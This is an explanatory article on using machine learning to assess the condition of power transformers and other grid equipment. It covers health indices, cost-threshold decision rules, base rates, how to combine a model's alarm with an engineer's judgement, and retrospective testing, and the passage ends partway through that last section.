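# Machine-learning condition assessments of power equipment: trust and accountability in maintenance and replacement decisions

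## How power equipment is assessed and who acts on the result

A condition assessment is a judgement of how worn or faulty a piece of equipment is. Electricity companies assess their transformers, circuit breakers and other machines using tests, inspections and sensor data. An asset manager, the person or team that decides which equipment to inspect, repair, replace or leave in service, then acts on the results. For most of the industry's history, engineers made these assessments from laboratory reports, published rules and their own experience. Companies increasingly add machine learning, which is software that works out its rules from past examples instead of using rules written by an engineer. Its output may be a diagnosis, an alarm or a place in a ranking, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give it relative to an engineer's opinion. A wrong decision can lead to a blackout or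 a fire, or to millions spent on replacing a sound machine.

### Transformers, bushings and circuit breakers

A power transformer changes the voltage of electricity between parts of the grid. Power travels long distances at high voltage because less of it is lost as heat, and transformers near towns lower the voltage for local use. Inside the tank, copper windings and an iron core sit in oil that insulates and cools them, according to the *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) from the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances supply and demand in Great Britain. The largest transformers are about the size of a two-storey house and weigh up to 400 tons, according to Fortune's *America's grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026). Current enters and leaves through bushings, which are insulated passages that carry a high-voltage conductor through the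 tank wall. A circuit breaker is a switch that can interrupt the very large current of a short circuit, which it must do in a fraction of a second to protect nearby equipment.

Many transformer faults occur in the insulation, which consists of the oil and the paper around the windings. Heat, moisture and oxygen weaken both over decades. When the insulation fails, current arcs through it and can ignite the oil. Bushings fail in a similar way. Water gets in, the insulation short-circuits, and the porcelain can burst and throw fragments at neighbouring equipment. The bushing may look normal from the outside beforehand. A breaker may stay closed for months and then stick or open too slowly when a fault occurs. Breakers further back then have to clear the fault, which disconnects many more customers.

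### What a replacement costs

Spares are scarce because manufacturers build large transformers to order. *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, a US Department of Energy presentation (Pereira, 2026), estimates that manufacturers build about 1.3 units per design, so one company's spare will rarely suit another's substation.

Recent European contracts for transformers of 50 to 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA, the measure of how much power a transformer can handle) were priced at $30,000 to $35,000 per MVA, according to the consultancy Rystad Energy in Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*. At that rate a 100 MVA transformer costs $3 million to $3.5 million. Buyers in Europe and North America wait two to three years for power transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers, about twice as long as in 2019, and some large transformers take three to six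 years. In 2010 American buyers waited 5 to 16 months, according to Reliamag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet*. Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* cites the consultancy Wood Mackenzie's estimates that in 2025 power transformers cost 77% more than in 2019, and circuit breakers 47% more than in 2021.

Rystad thinks the worst transformer delays may end within a year. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University are less optimistic about the United States. They project that supply will fall almost 15% short over the next four years if demand stays high, but will keep up if demand grows modestly, according to Tuddenham (2026) in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*. At least one broker, Patrick Tarver, denies that there is a shortage. He told Power Magazine that he could deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the drawings, and he blames the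 delays on utilities' habit of buying from familiar suppliers. Tarver has a commercial interest in this claim, but Rystad's findings lend it some support, since one Chinese manufacturer has reportedly delivered very large units to the United States in a year.

Even a year is a long time to run a substation with a transformer missing. An asset manager who orders a replacement only after a failure has to operate without the transformer until the new one arrives, while one who orders too early spends millions and takes a factory slot that a weaker site may need. This is why there is interest in any method that can identify which transformer to replace some years ahead.

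### What engineers can measure

The standard test of a transformer's interior is dissolved gas analysis. Faults inside the tank break down the oil and paper, producing gases that dissolve in the oil. A laboratory or a monitor on the tank extracts and measures each gas, and an engineer or a program infers the fault from the mixture. Zahra, Imdad and colleagues (2025), who reviewed machine learning for transformer health, reproduce one scoring scheme in which hydrogen reaches the worst band above 320 parts per million and acetylene above 3. Acetylene's threshold is so low because producing the gas takes something like the heat of an arc. Engineers also look at how fast each gas is rising and at the ratios between gases, for which there are several published methods. These methods rely on expert judgement, as Zahra and colleagues note, and different defects can produce the same gases.

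Moisture lowers the voltage that insulation can withstand. Partial discharge is a small spark that crosses only part of the insulation, and each spark sends out a pulse of current and radio waves that instruments can detect. Infrared cameras find parts that run hotter than they should, such as a loose joint.

| Measurement | What it can reveal | Must the equipment be off? |
|---|---|---|
| Gases in the main tank's oil | Overheating, discharge or arcing inside the tank | No |
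| Moisture in the main tank's oil | Weakened insulation | No |
| Oil samples from a bushing | Water or a fault inside the bushing | Yes |
| Partial discharge | Flaws in insulation | No, with radio-frequency surveys or permanent sensors |
| Infrared inspection | Hot joints, poor cooling | No; the equipment has to be carrying load |
| Electrical tests of windings and bushings | Damaged windings, failing insulation | Usually |

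Tests that require switching equipment off are rare. Since 2023, National Grid Electricity Transmission, which owns the high-voltage network in England and Wales, has allowed five years between rounds of basic maintenance on its big transformers. It plans bushing samples separately. Infrared and radio-frequency surveys can be done while a transformer is live. NESO judged that these surveys would not identify moisture in a bushing, though they might identify problems the moisture had caused. A program that rescores a transformer every hour may therefore be using a bushing result that is several years old.

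### The health index

An asset manager with 800 transformers cannot read 800 gas histories, so companies compress the measurements into a health index, a single score that combines many measurements of an asset's condition. The usual method is a weighted sum. Engineers give each component or test a score *s*, choose a weight *w* for its importance, and add up the products:

H = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, with weights that sum to 1.

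An invented example shows the problem with this. Scores run from 0 (as new) to 10 (about to fail). Transformer A is in good condition except for one bushing that is about to fail. Transformer B is evenly worn and in no immediate danger.

| Component | Weight | Transformer A | Transformer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gases in the main tank | 0.30 | 1 | 4 |
| Paper ageing | 0.25 | 2 | 4 |
| Oil quality | 0.20 | 1 | 4 |
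| Tap changer (the switch that adjusts voltage) | 0.10 | 2 | 4 |
| Bushings | 0.10 | 10 | 4 |
| Cooling | 0.05 | 0 | 4 |
| Health index | | 2.20 | 4.00 |

B ranks as more urgent. If A's bushing were healthy and scored 1, A's index would be 1.30, so the bushing's imminent failure changes the index by less than one point out of ten.

The usual remedy is to rank each unit by its worst component. *A Practical Approach for Assessing Transformer Asset Health Indices*, written by staff of the monitoring equipment supplier Camlin Energy and published in Transformer Technology, describes one version. The digit before the decimal point is the worst component's grade, from 1 to 5, and the digits after it come from the weighted sum. The top-ranked transformer in the paper's sample fleet scores 5.12. Its overall health is close to good, at 0.12, but it ranks first because one component is past the highest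 risk threshold. If a score of 10 earns grade 5 and a score of 4 earns grade 2, transformer A above becomes 5.22 and B becomes 2.40.

This rule fixes the ranking, but it lets one broken sensor send a healthy transformer to the top of the list. The ranking also depends heavily on the thresholds, and Camlin keeps its own confidential. The rule cannot account for components left out of the score. National Grid Electricity Transmission's end-of-life score, which runs from 0 to 100, omits bushings because the company can replace them separately. That is reasonable for deciding whether to buy a new transformer, but it makes the score a poor guide to whether the old one is safe to leave switched on.

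Tony McGrail, an engineer at the testing firm Doble who once managed substation assets, sets a stricter standard in Transformers Magazine's *Think of a number…* (2020). Two assets with the same index should need action on the same timescale, and a worse index should always mean a shorter one. A reader should be able to trace an index back to the data and type of failure behind it. He rejects weighted systems that understate urgency, and he suggests comparing the indices with past failure rates. If they imply that 20% of assets need replacing within a year, but about 1% have failed in a typical year, something is wrong with the indices.

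A health index also leaves out the consequences of a failure. Companies therefore convert the index into a probability of failure and multiply that by the consequences. *Beyond Traditional Asset Management* (Catterson, Segovia Garcia and Aizpurua, 2017) describes how British distribution companies agreed on a common method for this, with five bands for health and four for the importance of the asset. The paper notes that turning raw measurements into bands remained somewhat subjective, so an engineer's opinion affects the score before any machine learning is used.

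### The jobs machine learning does

The oldest of these jobs is classifying faults. Developers train a program on past gas samples, each paired with the fault that engineers eventually found, and the program learns which gas mixtures go with which fault. Given a new sample, it returns a label such as "arcing" or "overheating", often with a probability. Zahra and colleagues write that such programs reduce dependence on scarce specialists, give more consistent answers, and can assess a great many transformers.

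Anomaly detection needs no examples of failure. The program learns how a transformer normally behaves, such as how warm its oil gets at a given load and in given weather, and raises an alarm when the readings depart from that pattern. It cannot identify the cause, which may be a stuck fan or a faulty thermometer.

Other programs rank a whole fleet by the risk of failure over the next year or so, using age, design, location, test results and past outages. They need past failures to learn from, and there are few at the highest voltages. Catterson and colleagues point out that transmission companies try to remove equipment before it fails, so nobody knows for certain how much longer it would have lasted. Some developers avoid the problem by training a program to predict the health index instead. The program then learns to reproduce a formula that experts wrote, so if the formula hides a bad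 bushing by averaging its score with those of other parts, the program will hide it too.

Image recognition software marks cracked insulators or hot joints in photographs and infrared pictures from drones, helicopters and inspectors on foot, so that a person can check them. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, turn decades of free-text inspection notes and work orders into tables that other programs can use. A work order is a recorded instruction to inspect, test or repair equipment, and old ones contain a lot of information about how equipment has behaved. Catterson and colleagues observed in 2017 that such records were hard to align with monitoring data. If a model misreads a note, it puts a wrong entry in the data that every later assessment uses.

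### From a reading to a decision

Suppose the gas monitor on an old transformer records acetylene at 4 parts per million, up from less than 1 a month earlier. A tester draws an oil sample by hand and sends it to a laboratory, in case the monitor is faulty. The laboratory confirms the figure. Software from an outside supplier recalculates the transformer's score, labels the fault as arcing and moves the unit from sixtieth to third in the fleet ranking. An asset engineer who knows this type of transformer reads the gas history, checks how heavily the unit has been loaded and considers whether the label makes sense. If it does, the engineer raises a work order for an internal inspection.

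The inspection requires an outage, so the work order goes to an outage planner, who looks for a week when the rest of the network can carry the load. Other jobs need the same week. Meanwhile, the asset manager has to decide whether to run the transformer as before, run it at reduced load, switch it off at once, or order a new one. The board or a committee under it releases the money for a new transformer, within risk limits the board has set. The regulator, Ofgem in Great Britain, takes no part in the individual decision. Maintenance policy is the owner's responsibility, as NESO explains, but Ofgem uses a risk measure to judge what a company's replacement work achieves, and funding depends partly on the result.

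A reading loses detail each time someone passes it on. Transformers Magazine warns that the planners and financial staff who receive an index understand numbers and spreadsheets but rarely the machines, and that a bare number can leave them feeling they know all they need to. Sometimes nobody takes the action a reading calls for. At North Hyde in west London, where a transformer caught fire in 2025, the owner had recorded a dangerous moisture result in 2018 but had not taken the action its own guidance required. That failure did not involve machine learning.

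### Trust and accountability

Trusting an assessment means acting on it without redoing the work behind it. How much trust is appropriate depends on the action. An asset engineer may reasonably order another oil sample based on a program's alarm alone, since a sample costs little, but refuse to cancel a transformer's inspection based on a good score from the same program.

Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and having to bear the consequences if it was wrong. It falls on people and organisations. The engineer answers to the asset manager, the asset manager to the board, and the licensee (the company licensed to run the network) to the regulator. Software cannot be accountable because it has no job or licence to lose, and a person must decide whether to take responsibility for any explanation it produces.

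The person who trusts an assessment is not always the one held accountable for the decision. An outage planner who never saw the program's output may have to explain why an inspection waited two years. The supplier's data scientist, whose ranking everyone relied on, may be accountable only under the terms of a contract.

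## The theory of weighing a model against an expert

In decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, a program's alarm and an engineer's opinion are both evidence about how likely a transformer is to fail. The asset manager combines them into one probability, then uses it to weigh the cost of acting against the cost of a failure.

A hypothetical company owns 1,000 transformers, 5 of which will fail this year unless someone intervenes. Its machine-learning model flags 4 of those 5, along with about 50 others that would have run without trouble. A failure costs the company £10 million, an inspection £50,000 and a replacement £3 million.

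These figures are illustrative, but the failure rate is close to published ones. *Analysis of AC Transformer Reliability*, a survey by CIGRE, the international council on large electric systems, counted 1,204 major failures in more than 425,000 transformer-years, or about 2.8 a year for every 1,000 transformers. An earlier CIGRE survey, summarised in NS Energy's *A new assessment of power transformer reliability*, works out at 5.8 per 1,000. That survey's "major failures" include cases where engineers took a transformer out of service for long repairs after a reliable warning, so some would have cost far less than £10 million.

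### The cost-ratio rule

Let p be the probability that a transformer will fail this year, C the cost of acting and L the loss if it fails. A company that acts pays C whatever happens. A company that does nothing loses L with probability p, which averages out at pL over many such decisions. Acting is cheaper when C is less than pL, which means when

p > C/L.

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* derives the rule for users of weather forecasts, who have had versions of it since the early twentieth century. For the invented company, an inspection is worth its cost when the chance of failure is above 0.5% (£50,000 divided by £10 million), and a replacement is worth its cost when the chance is above 30%.

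A transformer with a 5% chance of failing is therefore worth inspecting, even though it will probably be fine. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that sensibly refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. Because L differs from site to site, two companies can own identical transformers, agree on the probability of failure and rightly make different decisions.

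Richardson points out that the rule assumes someone can put every consequence into numbers and that the company cares only about its long-run average cost. A death or a city's blackout is hard to price, and a company that one large fire could bankrupt has reason to care about more than the average. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, simulated warnings of a rare hazard. Average losses were lowest when the system gave false alarms on 8% of the occasions when nothing happened, but very large losses were lowest when it did so on 23%. A company that fears disaster should therefore act at lower probabilities than C/L. However, Roulston and Smith (2004) found that the best threshold for a warning can lie above C/L if false alarms make people stop responding.

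The rule also assumes that acting prevents the loss. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) uses the medical version of the rule, in which the threshold for treating a patient rises as the treatment becomes less effective. If an action prevents only a share e of the failures, the threshold becomes C/(eL). For an inspection that saves half of the failing transformers, the threshold rises from 0.5% to 1%.

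If the company would have replaced the transformer in four years anyway, the cost of acting now is less than £3 million, because the company is only paying earlier and giving up four years of use. If that cost is £1 million, the threshold for replacement falls to 10%.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against letting the consequences of a disease influence the estimate of its probability, because the calculation then counts them twice. The same mistake is easy to make when scoring assets. The open-source tool in *Refining Open-Source Asset Management Tools* (Rajora, Sanz-Bobi and colleagues, 2026) has a "life assessment" score that includes how badly a failure would affect customers, and a separate economic score that includes the number of customers affected. A transformer that supplies a hospital could therefore look closer to failure than an identical one that supplies a warehouse.

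### What an alarm means when failures are rare

The invented company's year looks like this:

| | Will fail | Will not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 4 | 50 | 54 |
| No alarm | 1 | 945 | 946 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

Of the 54 transformers with an alarm, 4 will fail, so a transformer with an alarm has a 7.4% chance of failing. This is the model's positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are true. It is low even though the model catches 80% of failing transformers and raises false alarms on only 5% of healthy ones. Healthy transformers outnumber failing ones by 199 to 1, so even a 5% false alarm rate produces about 50 false alarms for every 4 true ones.

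Psychologists ran into this problem with personality tests, and the classic paper on it is Meehl and Rosen (1955), *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. A test for something rare can easily make more mistakes than a person who ignores the test and always predicts the common outcome. The invented model classifies 949 of 1,000 transformers correctly. A program that never raised an alarm would classify 995 correctly but would be useless. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a supplier's claim of "95% accuracy" without also knowing the base rate, which is how often failures happen in the fleet as a whole.

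A 7.4% chance of failure is well above the threshold for inspection but well below that for replacement. Inspecting all 54 transformers costs £2.7 million and saves £40 million if inspections prevent the failures. Replacing them all costs £162 million for the same saving. Replacement would save more than it costs only if a model that caught 4 failures raised no more than 13 alarms in total, at most 9 of them false.

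The model is still very valuable to this company. Without it, the company has to assign every transformer the same 0.5% chance of failing, which is exactly the threshold for an inspection. Inspecting them all would cost £50 million, the same as inspecting none and paying for five failures. With the model, the company pays £2.7 million for inspections and £10 million for the failure that the model misses. Richardson measures a forecast's value by its saving as a percentage of what a perfect forecast would save, which is 75% for this model.

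The 7.4% positive predictive value is specific to this fleet. In a fleet that fails at the rate in CIGRE's newer survey, the same model, with the same hit rate and false alarm rate, would have a positive predictive value of about 4.3%. Elkan gives a formula for correcting a model's probabilities when the base rate changes, provided nothing else about the population has changed. In odds form, the formula multiplies the model's odds by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old ones.

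The correction can be large, because developers often train models on equal numbers of failing and healthy transformers to include enough failures. Suppose such a model gives a transformer an 80% chance of failing. That is odds of 4 to 1, from a training set where the odds were even. In the invented fleet the odds of failure are 1 to 199, so the corrected odds are 4 to 199, or about a 2% chance. An asset manager who relied on the 80% figure would order a new transformer when an inspection was the right response.

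### Adding the engineer's finding

Suppose an engineer visits a transformer with an alarm and finds something worrying, such as an unusual noise from one side of the tank. The company knows from past cases that engineers report such findings ten times as often for transformers about to fail as for healthy ones. This factor of ten is the likelihood ratio of the finding.

Odds make it easy to combine the two pieces of evidence. After the alarm, the odds of failure are 4 to 50. The finding multiplies them by ten, which gives 40 to 50, or a 44% chance of failure. That is above the 30% threshold, so replacement is now better than doing nothing.

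Counting transformers gives the same answer. Over ten such years, the model flags 540 transformers, of which 40 are failing and 500 are healthy. If the engineer reports the noise in 80% of the failing ones and 8% of the healthy ones, that is 32 failing and 40 healthy transformers. So 32 of the 72 transformers with both an alarm and a reported noise, or 44%, are failing.

Neither piece of evidence could have justified the replacement alone. The alarm gives 7.4%, and the noise alone would give only 4.8%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes the same situation in medicine. When a disease is very rare and treatment requires high confidence, the doctor and the program may each fall short of that confidence, and advice that is almost useless alone can be very valuable to someone who has different evidence. The same reasoning applies to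 transformers, because failures are rare and replacements are expensive.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying by ten is correct only if, among transformers the model has flagged, the finding is still ten times as likely in those that are failing as in those that are not. This condition holds if the engineer's evidence and the model's are independent once we know whether the transformer is failing. It may not hold at all when the engineer and the model use the same data.

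Suppose the model raised its alarm because of acetylene in the oil, and the engineer reads the same laboratory report and calls the acetylene worrying. The engineer would have said so about all 54 flagged transformers, including the 50 healthy ones, so the opinion doesn't help distinguish failing transformers from healthy ones, and the chance of failure is still 7.4%. A manager who multiplies the odds by ten anyway gets 44% and spends £3 million to avoid an expected loss of £740,000.

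Partial overlap is probably more common. The engineer may have read the gas report and also walked around the transformer. What matters is how much likelier the finding is in failing transformers among those with an alarm:

| Likelihood ratio among flagged transformers | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 1 (nothing new) | 7.4% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 10 (fully independent) | 44% |

The finding must be at least 5.4 times more likely in failing transformers than in others to justify replacing the transformer rather than doing nothing. If even half of the finding's apparent strength comes from data the model has already used, it may not meet that threshold.

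It is therefore worth asking an engineer what their opinion is based on before asking how confident they are. The opinion adds more if it draws on evidence the model never received, such as a radio-frequency survey, a bushing test, or news that a sister transformer has failed elsewhere. A second reading of the gas history adds much less. Even if the engineer and the model reach their conclusions independently, the same bad data can mislead both. If a technician swapped the labels on two oil samples, both will be wrong about both transformers, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

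Amin and colleagues modeled people who treat overlapping advice as if it were independent. Advice helps such a person when the overlap is low. At intermediate overlap, a weak program makes the person's decisions worse than they would be without advice, and only a stronger program makes up for the double counting. When the overlap is high, it is always better to let either the person or the program decide alone. These results come from a mathematical model, not from experiments on people who receive a model's advice.

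A manager with a new model usually doesn't know how accurate it is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, worked out when such a person can still be sure of benefiting. If the person knew exactly how the model's output, their own judgement and the truth were related, any new information in the output would help. Without that knowledge, they can guarantee an improvement if the output has at least some minimum relationship with the truth and the model's errors do not tend to coincide with their own. If the errors do coincide, the guarantee requires

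γ < δ × n.

Covariance measures how far two quantities move together. Here γ is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that the person considers possible, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the model's output and the truth, and n is the share of the variation in the person's judgements that is noise. A good engineer has a small n, and so is guaranteed a smaller gain from a model that makes the same mistakes.

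Byun and Wilder compared people's predictions with those of large language models on forecasting and social science questions and found that the errors coincided. Telling the language models to focus on what others might have missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it. The study did not cover power transformers, but an engineer and a gas model that both learned from the same published gas limits have an obvious reason to make the same errors.

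### Calibration and uncertainty

The cost-ratio rule compares a probability with a ratio of costs, so it needs calibrated probabilities. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, among transformers that it gives a 7% chance of failing, about 7 in 100 should fail. Richardson notes that if a forecast's probabilities are consistently too high or too low, its producers can generally correct them by relabelling. If transformers marked 20% have failed 5% of the time, the label should be changed to 5%.

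A model can rank transformers well and still be badly calibrated. According to Elkan, naive Bayes classifiers, a common type of program, tend to put cases in the right order, but their probabilities are usually too close to 0 or 1. A good ranking is enough for a company that has the budget for exactly 54 inspections and only has to choose which transformers to inspect, but it is not enough for deciding whether 54 is the right number.

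Many health indices leave the urgency of action unclear and do not indicate whether to repair or replace a transformer, according to Transformers Magazine's *Evidence-based asset management*. One recent example, a tool by Rajora and colleagues, sorts transformers into five equal bands on a scale from 0 to 1 and recommends "immediate replacement or refurbishment" above 0.8. The score ranks transformers by relative risk and does not predict failures, so nobody can say whether a score of 0.8 is above the 30% threshold. The tool's designers chose the weights that balance risk against cost without calibrating them on real outcomes, and they tested it on 100 synthetic transformers.

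Checking calibration is slow when failures are rare. If the invented company left its 54 flagged transformers alone, it should expect about 4 failures in a year, but could easily see 1 or 8 by chance. A year of results would therefore barely distinguish a true probability of 2% from one of 15%. A sensible company would also intervene, which makes the results harder to interpret. *One page summaries of VulPro results*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, reports that its health index model gives higher failure rates than the historical record, partly because companies replaced worn transformers before they could fail. The cost-ratio rule needs the failure rate that would apply if nobody intervened, so forcing the model to match the historical record could make it too optimistic.

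A model may also give a range for its probability, for example "7%, but anywhere from 2% to 20%". For a single choice between acting and not acting, only the properly averaged probability matters. Byun and Wilder make a similar point, that doubts about a model's quality affect the decision only through the final probability. The range matters when the company could find out more before deciding. A range from 2% to 20% lies entirely between the invented company's thresholds for inspection and replacement, so narrowing it would not change the decision. A range from 10% to 50% crosses the threshold for replacement, so further tests could change the decision and save £3 million.

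### Which cases to pass to a person

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, gave doctors a rule based on two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor withholds treatment. Above the upper one, the doctor treats without further tests. In between, the doctor orders a test and bases the treatment decision on the result.

To apply the same calculation to the invented company, suppose an inspection detects 9 in 10 failing transformers and wrongly condemns 1 in 100 healthy ones, and the company replaces every transformer it condemns. Inspecting is then better than doing nothing when the chance of failure is above about 1.3%. This is higher than the 0.5% of the simple rule because the company now also pays for replacements and inspections miss some failures. Replacing a transformer without an inspection is best only above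 about 80%. At a 44% chance of failure, replacement is better than doing nothing, but inspecting first is better still, costing £1.7 million on average against £3 million for immediate replacement. This assumes the inspection can happen soon. If the first available outage is six months away, the upper threshold is lower.

A deferral rule applies this thinking by having the program handle some cases itself and pass the rest to an engineer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls the cases where the program is wrong and the person right the "opportunity", and those where the program is right and the person wrong the "risk". Passing on a group of cases improves accuracy if the opportunity in that group is larger than the risk.

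With equipment, a missed failure costs far more than an unnecessary inspection, so counting correct decisions is not enough. Suppose the company lets its engineer cancel any inspection if there is no worrying noise. Over ten years the engineer correctly dismisses 460 false alarms and wrongly dismisses 8 real ones. The engineer is right 98% of the time, but the dismissed transformers have a 1.7% chance of failing, which is above the threshold for an inspection. The 8 failures cost £80 million, while inspecting all 468 transformers and dealing with the results would have cost about £67 million.

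The engineer's review is far more useful before a replacement than before an inspection. Replacing all 540 flagged transformers would cost £1.62 billion and prevent £400 million of losses. Replacing only the 72 that the engineer is also worried about would cost £216 million and prevent £320 million. On these figures, the company should require the engineer's agreement before it replaces a transformer, but should not let the engineer cancel an inspection just because nothing seems wrong. However, if an inspection condemned 1 healthy transformer in 20, the threshold for inspecting would rise to 3.1% and the engineer would be right to cancel.

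Many deferral rules refer the cases where the program is least confident to an engineer. For a program that answers "failing" or "healthy", these are cases with probabilities near 50%, which almost no transformer reaches. The cases worth an engineer's time are those near a threshold for action, where new evidence could change the decision. There is also a strong argument for referring any transformer that differs from those in the training data, such as a new design, whatever probability the program gives. The program's confidence is based on the old designs and may be meaningless for the new one.

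### The case for the formula

So far the engineer has been a source of evidence for a calculation. Many engineers would rather weigh all the evidence themselves, including the model's output. Psychologists have studied this alternative for a century and have generally found it no more accurate than a calculation, and often less accurate.

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the information in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a formula does so using the rates of past outcomes. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews the evidence since then. In one analysis of 136 comparisons, formulas and other mechanical rules were clearly more accurate than experts in 46%, about equal in 48% and clearly worse in less than 6%. In another analysis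 of 48 comparisons, 52% favoured the statistical method and 10% the expert.

The formulas can be very crude. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners 0 or 1 on each of 21 factors and added up the points. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime after release, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

Recht argues that this outcome follows almost automatically from how researchers score the contest. Take all the cases with identical recorded data, and let q be the share in which the event happened. Any method that uses only those data has to give all of them the same prediction, p. If the penalty for each prediction is the squared error, the average penalty is

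q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is smallest when p = q. The best possible prediction is the past rate, as long as the future resembles the past. An expert who looks at the same data can match this by giving the same number every time, but cannot beat it on average. In practice experts vary from one case to the next, and the variation costs them accuracy.

An expert who adjusts a formula's answer does not necessarily improve it. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* describes a study in which counsellors who changed a statistical prediction tended to make it less accurate, although the result was only borderline significant. In the same study, counsellors who were poor at predicting did as well as the good ones once they could use the statistical table.

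Meehl limited his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers and to machine-readable data. It therefore covers predicting whether a transformer will fail within a year, but often not working out what is wrong with the transformer and what to do about it. Meehl thought experts indispensable for open-ended questions.

### The broken leg

Meehl also described the best reason for overriding a formula. Suppose an actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the table and predict that he will stay at home, because the table does not account for the injury.

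Suppose an engineer knows that the acetylene in the oil came from contamination by last week's repair crew, and the model has no record of the repair. The engineer should override the alarm, because the chance of failure is roughly what it was before the alarm. An engineer's knowledge can also justify a higher estimate of risk than the model's, for example when the engineer sees oil running down a bushing and the model's score doesn't account for the leak.

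These cases are convincing because the expert has a definite fact that the model did not have, and its connection with the outcome is well understood. An engineer who reads the same gas history as the model and says that a transformer "doesn't feel like a failure" has not found a broken leg. Because people can see broken legs everywhere, Meehl proposed recording every occasion when the expert says that a case is different and checking how often the expert turns out to be right. If the formula still does better on those occasions, the company should stop allowing the overrides.

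Judging an engineer's overrides by their outcomes takes time when failures are rare. Suppose an engineer dismisses 20 alarms a year, and the company leaves those transformers alone. If the engineer has no skill at spotting false alarms and each transformer has a 7.4% chance of failing in a year, there is about a one in five chance that none of them will fail in the first year. The chance that none will fail in two years is about 5%. A large company could get an answer in a few years, but one with a few dozen transformers may never get one. It would have to judge overrides by the reasons engineers give, which it can check at once, such as a claim that the repair crew contaminated the oil.

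### Where failures are too few to count

The case for the formula is weakest for rare failures. Recht's argument shows that nobody can beat the true rate, q, but a company has to estimate q from past cases. Suppose a company has owned 50 transformers of one design for ten years. At the rate in CIGRE's newer survey, it should expect 1.4 failures, and there is about a one in four chance that it has had none. No failures in 500 transformer-years is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.6% a year, which is above the invented company's simple threshold for an inspection. CIGRE could not draw statistically significant conclusions about transformers at solar and wind farms because they had not been in service long enough.

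Recht points out that statistical rules also go out of date as the population changes, and that missing data remain a serious problem for them. Both problems are familiar in substations, where companies change how they load their transformers and old test records have gaps. Utilities also often have fewer outcomes to count than the parole boards and colleges in Meehl's studies did. Tests on past cases are needed to determine how accurate models are on real equipment.

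Engineers are not necessarily better than models at predicting rare failures, because they have seen few failures too. Recht quotes the epidemiologist Bradford Hill, who observed in 1952 that doctors also base their choices on what they have seen happen before, sometimes in only two or three cases. If the future is completely unlike the past, neither the expert nor the formula has anything to base a prediction on.

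A company without a large number of failures to learn from can still get some of the formula's consistency. Meehl distinguished statistical rules from the broader class of mechanical rules, which only have to give the same answer for the same data. A health index with weights chosen by experts is a mechanical rule. There is no reason to assume it is calibrated, but it gives two identical transformers the same score, which an expert who gets tired or has a change of mind may not.

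Engineers have knowledge that does not come from counting failures. They know why an arc produces acetylene and how water gets into a bushing, so they can reason about a design that has never failed. They can also collect evidence that nobody has recorded yet. When the model's probability is based on only a few failures, paying £50,000 for an engineer to open the tank will usually be more useful than asking the engineer for an opinion on the probability.

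## Tests of models and experts on past cases

In a retrospective test, researchers run a model on equipment whose outcome they already know. These tests are quick and cheap because researchers don't have to wait for new failures, and they produce most of the published accuracy figures for power-transformer models.

### How a test on past cases works

Researchers collect old records, such as gas samples, and label each one with the answer the model should give ("arcing", "overheating", "healthy"). They train the model on some of the records (the training set) and run it on the rest (the test set) without showing it the labels. Accuracy is the share of test records where the model's answer matches the label.

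A test of failure prediction also needs a cut-off date. To find out whether a model could have predicted the failures of 2024, researchers should give it only the data the company had at the end of 2023. Otherwise the data may include records of the failures themselves, such as work orders to replace failed units, and the test would overstate how well the model predicts failures.

Overall accuracy can hide poor results on the faults that matter most. Here is an invented test on 400 samples from faulty transformers:

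| Fault | Samples | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overheating | 300 | 290 | 97% |
| Partial discharge | 80 | 70 | 88% |
| Arcing | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| All | 400 | 364 | 91% |

The model is 91% accurate overall but misses 16 of the 20 arcing faults. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages correctly identified for each of the three fault types, is 68%. That is a fairer summary, but an asset manager would still want to know that the model identifies only 20% of arcing faults.

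### Results on gas data

Jin (2024), in *Real-time Condition Monitoring and Asset Management of Oil-Immersed Power Transformers*, trained convolutional neural networks, which are best known for recognising images, on readings from online gas monitors. One network identified faults from five gases and was right about 86% of the time. Another estimated a transformer's remaining life from carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide, which ageing paper insulation gives off, and was about 85% accurate.

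Neither figure applies directly to a working fleet. Jin balanced the data artificially, but in a real fleet some faults are far rarer than others. Nobody can observe the remaining life of a transformer that is still running, so a score for remaining life usually measures agreement with another estimate.

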